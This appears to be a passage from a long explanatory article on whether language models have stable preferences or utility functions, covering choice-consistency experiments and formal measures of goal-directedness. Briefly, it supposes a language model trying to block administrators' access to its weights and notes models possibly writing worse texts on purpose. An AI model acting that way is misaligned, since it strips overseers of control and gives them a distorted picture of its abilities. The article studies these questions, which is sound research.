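The model then chooses the refund over the replacement in two out of three chats, the replacement over the voucher in two out of three, and the voucher over the refund in two out of three. The combined choices form a cycle, even though the choices within each chat follow a consistent ranking.

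A statistical model with several rankings of the outcomes often predicted a chat model's held-out choices better than one with a single ranking. The effective number of rankings, which gives less weight to rare ones, varied widely. In the runaway-car dilemmas, it was 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B and 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. For jokes, it was about three for Gemma.

Training on text by people who disagree could give a model competing sets of values, but some of these rankings may instead be different ways of guessing. Describing DeepSeek-R1 14B's choices about city populations also took about three rankings, even though there is only one correct order. Chawla and colleagues claim that the models choose as if they had several rankings, but make no claim about what happens inside them.

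### Portfolios and an irrelevant third option

A narrower subject allows more exact tests. Buchanan and Foster asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios, each described only by its expected return and its risk, measured as a standard deviation. The models answered with a single letter and no reasoning. Six diagnostics, each scored from 0 to 1, test whether the choices have the properties of preferences over portfolios.

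| Diagnostic | What a perfect score requires | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | All probability falls on the listed options | 0.758 | 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Two labels for the same portfolio are equally probable | 0.000 | 0.836 |
| Monotonicity | Higher return with lower risk is more probable | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Transitivity | Three pairwise choices form a ranking | 0.857 | 1.000 |
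| Continuity | Gradual changes to a portfolio pass through a point of indifference | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | A worse third option leaves the odds between the first two unchanged | 0.122 | 0.920 |

Transitivity was nearly perfect for most models. Eleven scored at least 0.957, and Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.857. The score covers only sets in which the first two comparisons form a chain, such as A over B and B over C, so choosing at random would give 0.5. Buchanan and Foster averaged out the effect of position before calculating the scores.

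Reflexivity measures that effect directly by offering the same portfolio as both A and B. Several models almost always picked the same label and scored close to zero. Buchanan and Foster point out that an investor loses no money this way, because both labels lead to the same portfolio. A model that breaks ties by picking the first option can still have a stable ranking, though the habit matters when two portfolios are nearly but not exactly equal.

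The failures of independence are more damaging. The extra portfolio has a lower return and a higher risk than both of the others, so adding it gives no reason to reconsider the choice between them. If each portfolio had a fixed utility and the only noise came from sampling, the odds between the original two would stay the same. The lowest average score in the table is Gemma 4 31B's 0.122. On a single menu, that score would mean the odds changed by a factor of about 15. The highest average, Llama 3.1 8B's 0.920, would mean a factor of about 1.2.

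Such a shift can leave the preference order unchanged. If the odds fall from 30 to 1 to 2 to 1, the same portfolio remains the favourite, and greedy decoding would still choose it. If the adviser samples its answers, however, the less probable recommendation would appear in a third of chats instead of one in 31. The results therefore support a stable order of portfolios for most models, but not stable utilities that determine how often each portfolio is chosen.

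Training can change some of these results. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B toward two chosen risk attitudes, and the attitudes fitted to its choices on new menus came close to both targets. Reflexivity rose from 0.836 to about 0.99. Independence rose to 0.948 for the nearly risk-neutral version but fell to 0.800 for the more cautious one, so teaching a model a utility function did not reliably make it ignore irrelevant options.

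### Spending a budget

Economists often test for utility maximization by letting people spend a fixed budget at changing prices. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes using these tests to evaluate and train language models, because the tests don't require anyone to say which choices are correct.

Suppose a model does a household's shopping with £10. When rice costs £1 a bag and beans cost £2, it buys two bags of rice and four of beans. When the prices swap, it buys four bags of rice and two of beans. Each time, the other basket would have cost only £8.

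These purchases contradict each other only if more food is better. Someone indifferent to all food could buy any basket, so a constant utility function would fit both purchases. But if extra food is always better, the first purchase shows a strict preference for the first basket, because the model could have bought the second basket and spent the remaining £2 on more food. The second purchase shows a strict preference for the second basket. The exact assumption needed is slightly weaker, namely that there is a better basket close to every basket.

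The *Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference* (GARP) extends this reasoning to chains of purchases. If a chain shows that basket $x$ is at least as good as basket $y$, then $x$ must not have cost less than $y$ on the occasion when the shopper bought $y$. Afriat's theorem states that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when some utility function of the required kind fits it. One can check this by looking for a utility level $u_t$ and a positive number $\lambda_t$ for each purchase $x_t$ at prices $p_t$, such that for every pair of purchases

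$$u_s - u_t \leq \lambda_t\, p_t \cdot (x_s - x_t)$$

In the example, the other basket is £2 cheaper both times. The conditions are therefore $u_2 - u_1 \leq -2\lambda_1$ and $u_1 - u_2 \leq -2\lambda_2$. Adding them gives $0 \leq -2(\lambda_1 + \lambda_2)$, which is impossible when $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are positive.

GARP either holds or fails, but researchers usually want to know how badly a model fails. To calculate the *critical cost efficiency index*, they shrink the budgets used to judge what else the shopper could have afforded, all by the same factor, until the contradiction disappears. In the example this happens at £8, so the index is 0.8. A score of 1 usually means there is no contradiction, but Andrews points out an exception. If the second basket had cost exactly £10 on the first occasion, GARP would still fail, but the slightest reduction of the budget would remove the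 contradiction, so the index would be 1. Drawing prices at random from a continuous range makes such ties practically impossible. Andrews also discusses indices that measure how much money someone could extract from the shopper. These are positive whenever GARP fails, but they can jump after a tiny change in what the shopper buys.

The test also needs a fixed role. A model shopping for a marathon runner should fill the basket differently from one shopping for a person with diabetes, so pooling their purchases could produce consistency violations even if neither made a mistake. Andrews therefore recommends giving the model one role for each batch of questions and checking consistency only within that batch. This makes the test fairer but narrows its conclusion, since a model may pass in every role without having preferences that persist across roles.

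*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023), an early study, gave GPT-3.5 budgets in four areas and compared its choices with those of human subjects.

| Area | GPT observations without a GARP violation | Average index, GPT | Average index, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 95 of 100 | 0.998 | 0.980 |
| Time | 89 of 100 | 0.997 | 0.985 |
| Social preferences | 81 of 100 | 0.997 | 0.967 |
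| Food | 92 of 100 | 0.999 | 0.963 |

Almost all (99.9%) of the simulated random shoppers violated GARP, so the test easily distinguishes GPT-3.5 from a random chooser. Its power to detect less obvious failures is limited because each task had only two goods and there were relatively few budgets. With two goods, whenever choices form a cycle, two of the purchases contradict each other, so the test doesn't cover conflicts that appear only in longer chains. A shopper who always spends half the budget on each good also passes. Andrews notes that richer tests are much easier to run on language models than on people, who tire of answering questions.

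### Gambles and moods

In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms on several families of models. Some questions gave the model a clear goal. Others left room for interpretation, and for these the researchers checked only whether the model's answers were consistent. Models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often than models that answered immediately, which often failed. The researchers conclude that there is no sound basis for using models in economic or game-theoretic settings if the models answer immediately.

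Without other instructions, the reasoning models tended to maximize expected winnings. Qwen3-4B, for example, switched from the sure amount to the gamble almost exactly where the gamble's expected value became larger. A model that calculates expected values and picks the larger one satisfies all four axioms. Its high score may therefore come from doing arithmetic on a familiar type of problem, and might not carry over to outcomes without a price.

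The choices also depended on the mood that the prompt described. Models prompted to feel mild fear never gambled, even when the odds were good. Prompts that described anger made Qwen3-4B gamble more, even when the gamble was worth less on average than the sure amount. Yet these emotional prompts reduced its compliance with the axioms only modestly. A model can be fairly coherent within each mood even though its preferences change between moods. A single utility function over sums of money doesn't fit all of these choices, but a separate one for each mood might.

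### From picking an outcome to working for it

All these experiments only ask a model to select an option, but people who worry about the values of AI systems usually want to know whether a model will act to bring about the outcomes it ranks highly. Mazeika and colleagues came slightly closer to testing this by asking open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire, though the models were still only stating choices. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

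Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether preferred outcomes make models work harder. They first fitted utilities for seven models in four areas: saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals of different species, and adopting various policies. These utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model in every area.

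The same models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the text won. The outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. A panel of three language models compared the two texts without seeing which outcome went with which text.

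The texts written for preferred outcomes won 51.2% of the comparisons that didn't end in a tie. The 95% confidence interval runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so the result is consistent with either chance or a very small effect. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement.

| What the researchers compared | Win rate | Combinations with a reliable improvement |
|---|---|---|
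| Preferred outcome against less preferred outcome | 51.2% | 0 of 28 |
| Direct instruction to make an effort against none | 76.8% | 25 of 28 |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 10 of 28 |

The second row shows that a direct instruction improved the models' writing, so they had not been writing as well as they could. This addresses the objection that a model that gains utility from either prize and loses none through effort should always write as well as it can, making the two texts equally good. The improvement also shows that the judges could detect better writing, although they may have partly rewarded length, since the instruction made texts longer.

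These results are evidence against a utility that depends only on outcomes and not on how the model brings them about. The fitted utilities predict answers to forced-choice questions well. Interpreting them as goals requires a coarser outcome map, which counts lives saved because the model answered "A" as the same outcome as lives saved because its essay won. Under that map, a model that cared about the ranked outcomes should have written better essays for the ones it preferred, provided it believed that better writing would help to fund them. The experiment doesn't measure that belief, so a defender of the utilities could still argue that the models treated the sponsor as fictional.

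The promised outcomes did sometimes affect the writing. When winning would fund a harmful cause, the models' texts won only 40.5% of comparisons with texts written for a competition that promised no funding. The researchers picked causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, without using the models' fitted rankings. The models may have been trying to lose, or the harmful words may have triggered a trained reluctance unrelated to winning. A utility function with two values, low for harmful causes and higher for everything else, would fit both this result and the absence of an effect among the ranked outcomes. It would contain none of the differences between nationalities or religions that the forced choices seemed to show.

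## Can simplicity separate a real utility function from a manufactured one?

A utility function fitted to some of a chat model's choices can often predict others, but the indicator utility can't, because computing its value for a new conversation requires running the model. This difference suggests a test that can be applied to any preference domain, which is to count a utility function as real only if it describes the behaviour more briefly, or predicts it better, than a list of the behaviour does.

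### Counting the bits

Shah's point that a utility function compresses a set of choices can be put in numbers. Suppose a model compares 100 outcomes in pairs. There are 4,950 pairs, so a table of its choices takes 4,950 bits, one for each yes-or-no answer. If the choices are transitive, a ranking of the outcomes contains the same information. There are $100!$ rankings, and picking one out takes

$$\log_2 100! \approx 525 \text{ bits}$$

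The ranking saves about 4,425 bits, which means that only about one table in $2^{4425}$ is transitive.

The shorter description also predicts answers to questions that haven't been asked. A researcher can build the ranking by placing outcomes one at a time, using each question to halve the range where the next outcome might belong. This takes at most 573 questions, and the ranking then predicts the answers to at least 4,377 others.

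A ranking can shorten the description even if the choices aren't perfectly transitive. If it gets 90% of the pairs right, a list of the 495 exceptions adds about 2,300 bits, and the total is still far below 4,950. If it gets fewer than about 69% right, the ranking and its exceptions take more bits than listing every choice directly.

The indicator utility is always slightly longer than the list of choices, because it contains the whole list plus an instruction to award a point for each match. For a chat model, it contains the entire network.

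### Shorter than which rival?

A utility function can be shorter than a plain list of a model's choices and still add nothing to a mechanical description of the model. For example, a model that always picks the option mentioned first has a very short utility function, which rewards picking the first option. The mechanical rule "pick the first option" describes the model just as briefly.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* therefore compares utility functions with mechanical descriptions. A program could predict a twitching robot by printing "twitch" over and over. A program that simulated the world and worked out which movement scores highest under the robot's indicator utility would be longer and no more accurate. For a chess program, though, it is much quicker to ask which move would help it win than to calculate its next move by hand from the source code.

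The chess example depends on how much effort prediction takes, which varies with the observer. Shah replied that many of his relatives predict their laptops best by treating them as if they had goals, and that this is no reason to fear a takeover by laptops. Another commenter objected that checking whether a utility function predicts a system best requires working out what the system does, which would already reveal whether it will deceive people. That is true if the check covers every situation, but it is less of a problem if a utility function fitted to easy, harmless tests also predicts behaviour in situations too dangerous to try.

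### Agents and devices

The comparison becomes a calculation in Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), *Agents and Devices*. A *device* hypothesis specifies directly how a system responds to its inputs. An *agent* hypothesis specifies a goal and predicts that the system will usually take the best action for it. Let $M_d$ and $M_g$ be the probabilities that the two kinds of hypothesis give to the observed actions, averaged over all hypotheses of each kind. If both kinds are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

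$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{actions}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

The test used a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. The devices react only to the triangle's last move and the cell in front of it, while each agent's goal is to reach one of the balloons. The table shows the negative logarithm of each probability, so lower numbers mean better predictions.

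| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Changes target halfway, if agents keep one goal | 64.5 | 92.1 |
| Changes target halfway, if agents may switch goals | 64.5 | 30.3 |

The method correctly classifies a clumsy agent as an agent. But the last two rows describe the same path, and how the method classifies it depends on whether the researcher allows agents to change their minds.

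Suppose the online shop's model advises 30 customers, five for each pair of remedies in each order. The device hypothesis has a separate choice rate for each of these six menus. The agent hypothesis has one of the six rankings of the remedies and a single error rate. All rates are equally likely before the test. If the model always follows one ranking, $M_d$ is 1/46,656 and $M_g$ is about 1/93, so the data favor the agent hypothesis by about 500 to 1. If the model always recommends the option mentioned first, the data favor the device hypothesis by about 100,000 to 1.

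If we replace the six rankings with 64 indicator utilities, one for each way of answering the six menus, every fixed pattern of answers favours the agent hypothesis by about 47 to 1, even the pattern of always picking the first option. This advantage arises only because the agents share one error rate across menus. If the devices also share one error rate, the two kinds of hypothesis become identical and the answers favour neither.

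Orseau and colleagues exclude such utilities from their experiment by allowing only four goals. For an unlimited list, they consider giving each hypothesis a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is its length in bits. But a device can be a program that contains a goal and a planner, so the agent description can be shorter by at most the length of the planner. Penalizing slow programs prevents this, because planning takes time, but if the agents' planning time isn't penalized too, everything may look like an agent. As one remedy, they suggest counting the length of a utility function twice, so that a 50-bit goal counts as 100 bits and a 10,000-bit indicator utility as 20,000. This penalizes utilities that copy the behaviour, but the theory doesn't determine that the factor should be two.

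### Kosoy's measure: easy to state, hard to achieve

Vanessa Kosoy's measure of goal-directedness requires the behaviour to be more complex than the goal and beliefs that explain it. Let $K$ be the length of the shortest program for something, and let $\zeta_0$ be a standard set of starting beliefs that favours simple environments. A policy $\pi$ has goal-directed intelligence of at least $g$ if there are a utility function $U$ and beliefs $\zeta$ such that every policy $\pi'$ that does at least as well as $\pi$ by their standard satisfies

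$$K(\pi') \geq K(U) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\zeta_0 \,\|\, \zeta) + g$$

The middle term is the KL divergence between the standard beliefs and the agent's, so it charges for unusual beliefs.

Suppose that winning at Go takes 500 bits to state, the beliefs take 1,500, and no program shorter than 10,000 bits plays as well as a certain player. The player then scores at least 8,000. The player's indicator utility takes about 10,000 bits, so it cannot give a positive $g$. A model that always picks the first option has a short utility function, but an equally short program performs as well, so it also scores about zero.

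The measure also gives a low score to the 100 ranked outcomes. The ranking takes 525 bits, and a program that looks up the higher-ranked outcome takes only slightly more. A stable preference can therefore take thousands fewer bits to describe than a table and still score almost zero for goal-directed intelligence, because acting on it requires no planning.

A program could also contain the goal and search through all possible plans. Such a program would be short but extremely slow, so Kosoy has a second version of the measure, in which complexity also includes computing time and memory. Someone has to choose how much weight to give each, and finding the least complex program that does as well as a large network is impractical.

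A high score doesn't determine exactly what the agent wants, either. In the comments on *The Learning Theoretic Agenda Status 2023*, a reader asked whether you could change a utility function in places the optimal policy never reaches. According to the reply, this does refute a conjecture in the post as stated. For example, if a coding agent never deletes a test, we can set the utility of everything that follows a deletion to zero, and the agent's behaviour will still be optimal.

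### How much a utility function improves prediction

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, score a utility function by how much better it predicts than random guessing. They call the score *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG). For a single decision among $n$ actions, the utility function predicts action $a$ with probability

$$q_\beta(a) \propto e^{\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid a]}$$

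where $\beta$ sets how reliably the agent picks better actions. The score uses whichever $\beta$ fits best:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta\; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\left[\ln q_\beta(a)\right] - \ln \frac{1}{n}$$

In one example, a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If it goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction gives an average log probability of −0.50. Guessing at random gives −0.69, and the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options. When the utility function is unknown, the score is the highest that any utility function over the chosen variables achieves.

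Applied to the shop's model, the score per chat depends on what those variables are.

| The model's advice | Best utility over remedies | Best utility over transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows one ranking | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Refund over replacement over voucher over refund | 0 | 0.69 |
| Always the first option, with each pair in both orders | 0 | 0.69 |

The second row scores zero over remedies because the three utility differences around a cycle add up to zero, so improving the prediction for one pair worsens it for another by at least as much.

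MEG doesn't penalize a utility function for its length, so it gives the indicator utility the highest possible score. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed toward its own actions, and that we would therefore learn little from scoring a language model on the text it outputs. They avoid the problem by excluding the system's actions from the variables that utility may depend on. They mention penalizing complex utility functions as an alternative.

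Even with suitable variables, the best-fitting utility function may not be the intended one. In one experiment, an agent on a small grid earned reward for reaching any square in a goal region. As the region grew, the true reward function explained the agent's behaviour less well, because more policies would have succeeded. The best-fitting utility function still scored highly, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares, and a narrower goal explained that better. By the same reasoning, if a model's true utility function values all remedies equally but the model always recommends refunds, the best-fitting utility function will favour refunds.

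### Trying this on language models

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, apply MEG's framework to a hypothetical language model that may be trying to block administrator access to its weights. They ask how one would distinguish a goal from a slightly more detailed version of it. For example, the model might want to block all administrators or only the one it has met. If every test involves that administrator, the two goals predict the same behaviour and get the same score. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness can't be an objective measure, only a sign of how well a formal model fits a system.

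That conclusion is right about the choice of variables, but evidence can still matter once researchers have fixed them. Other people can then run the same tests, and a test with a second administrator would distinguish the two goals in the example.

Another difficulty is that a low score may mean the model lacks ability. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a method by Tom Everitt and colleagues that first measures what a system can do and then calculates the best behaviour it could achieve with those abilities. Suppose a coding agent locates 90% of bugs in one test and repairs 80% of the bugs it is shown in another. If the two abilities are independent, it could find and fix 72% of bugs. If it fixes only 36% when asked to do the whole job, lack of ability doesn't explain the gap. The method measures how fully a model uses its abilities for a goal the tester has chosen, not which goals the model has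 of its own.

### Why the simplest explanation may be degenerate

*Agents and Devices* and MEG both assume that an agent tends to choose what serves its goal. But a real agent may make systematic mistakes, so an observer may have to infer both its reward function and its planner, the procedure that turns the reward into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann show that simplicity then fails to identify the right pair.

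Without a preference for simplicity, any reward function fits any policy, since the planner may ignore the reward and always output that policy. Such a planner looks contrived, and one might expect a simplicity requirement to exclude it. But suppose the true planner $p$ and reward $R$ produce the policy $\pi$. Running $p$ on $R$ is one way to compute $\pi$, so for some small constant $a$,

$$K(\pi) \leq K(p, R) + a$$

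Let $p_\pi$ be the planner that ignores its reward and outputs $\pi$. Pairing it with a reward of zero takes only a few more instructions than describing $\pi$, so for another small constant $b$,

$$K(p_\pi, 0) \leq K(\pi) + b \leq K(p, R) + a + b$$

If the true pair takes 10,000 bits to describe and the constants add up to 50, this degenerate pair takes at most 10,050. The same argument applies to the indicator reward paired with a planner that maximizes immediate reward.

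This doesn't prove that the degenerate pair wins. If the true pair were 50 bits shorter, a prior of $2^{-\ell}$ would favour it by a factor of about $10^{15}$. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore also argue that the true pair is considerably longer, because it contains information that the behaviour doesn't. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A full explanation has to specify how much of each price reflects this bias and how much reflects what the person wants. People's judgements about such questions differ between cultures, and even change with the order of the questions. This part of the argument is an informal but plausible conjecture.

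A second result doesn't depend on the conjecture. Reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds only a few bits to their description. Simplicity therefore barely helps us tell whether the shop's model wants customers to do well and is good at advising them, or wants them to do badly and is consistently wrong about how to achieve that.

The other measures have the same weakness. In the shop calculation, half of the agents' probability of 1/93 comes from the reversed ranking with an error rate near 100%. MEG gives a mouse that always avoids the cheese the same score as one that always finds it. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could make the score negative when a policy does worse than random, which amounts to assuming that agents are at least somewhat good at getting what they want.

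The ambiguity matters if someone wants to act on the inferred goal. If every reward function remains possible, then whatever policy a helper follows, its loss under at least one of them is at least half the largest possible loss. Watching the agent perform more tasks doesn't necessarily help, because a wrong reward function can be paired with another planner that fits the new behavior too.

### Hiding the policy in the beliefs

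An observer can also explain any behaviour by choosing the agent's beliefs. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove this for AIXI in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. AIXI is a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment, weights each by a prior probability and maximizes expected reward.

The *dogmatic prior* gives most of its weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows a chosen policy but gives zero reward forever after the first departure. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the ordinary environments hold $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ of the total weight. The expected value of departing is then at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, which is less than $\varepsilon$, so the agent never departs if following the policy is worth more than $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, an expected reward of just over 1% of the maximum is enough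 to keep the agent following the policy.

Experience doesn't correct the belief, because the two kinds of environment look identical until the agent deviates from the policy. A shop model that wants satisfied customers might always recommend the first option because it believes any other advice would make all customers unhappy forever, and it would never find out that this is false. For agents with a finite lifetime, Leike and Hutter show that every policy is the only optimal one under some prior. They also construct a prior under which all policies are equally good, as they are under a constant utility function.

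One can penalize strange beliefs, as Kosoy's measure does. In an ordinary programming language, the dogmatic prior takes about as many bits to describe as the policy it makes optimal, so it gives no shorter a description than the indicator utility does. But description lengths depend on the language. If a language has a built-in command that runs a particular chat model, that model's indicator utility may take only a few dozen bits. Changing the language changes every length by at most a constant, but that constant can exceed the length of the policy. Leike and Hutter consider requiring that any acceptable language have a short translation to and from a reference language. This excludes many rigged languages, but someone still has to choose the reference language.

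### What the repairs cost

Assuming that the agent is competent rules out reversed goals and planners that ignore their reward, but it also makes systematic errors look like preferences. If a model tends to pick the option labeled "A" regardless of its content, an observer who assumes competence will conclude that the model values whatever "A" stood for.

Exploration would undermine the dogmatic prior, because the agent would sometimes try the forbidden action and see what happens. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that methods such as Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and acts on it, can lessen AIXI's failures. But many agents don't explore this way, and a chat model with fixed weights may be unable to carry what it learns from one customer to the next. Leike and Hutter also warn that one kind of thorough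 exploration requires the agent to take actions that it expects to be very harmful or dangerous.

An observer who already knows an agent's goal can learn its beliefs by changing its environment. Levine describes an agent that chooses between two treatments, where a hidden condition determines which one works. Suppose the first helps only patients with the condition, the second helps only patients without it, and a researcher controls how common the condition is. If an agent that wants to cure as many patients as possible switches treatments when 40% of patients have the condition, it must believe that the first treatment's cure rate among the patients it can help is to the second's as 3 is to 2, because $0.4 \times 3 = 0.6 \times 2$. The researcher can infer this only by knowing that the agent wants cures, since Levine points out that nobody can recover both the goal and the beliefs from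 behaviour without further assumptions.

*Measuring Intelligence and Reverse Engineering Goals* proposes first measuring how well a system achieves aims that are useful for many different goals. Gathering energy is one such aim, since it would help both an agent that wants paperclips and an agent that wants staples. One would then compare equally capable systems and treat the differences between them, such as what they eventually build, as their goals. This avoids rewarding a system merely for matching its own behaviour. However, it builds resource-gathering into the definition of intelligence, so it can't provide independent evidence that intelligent systems will gather resources. It would also give a low score to a chat model that answers questions very well but doesn't gather resources.

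People often agree when they attribute goals and mistakes to each other. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as reasonable behaviour, which they call *normative assumptions*. They hope that a small set of these, combined with enough data, would be sufficient. For the shop's model, one such assumption might be that the order of the options has no value in itself. An observer could then treat the habit of picking the first option as an error and look for a ranking of remedies in the choices the habit doesn't explain. Someone who thinks the model really values the first option would need a reason from outside the transcripts to object.
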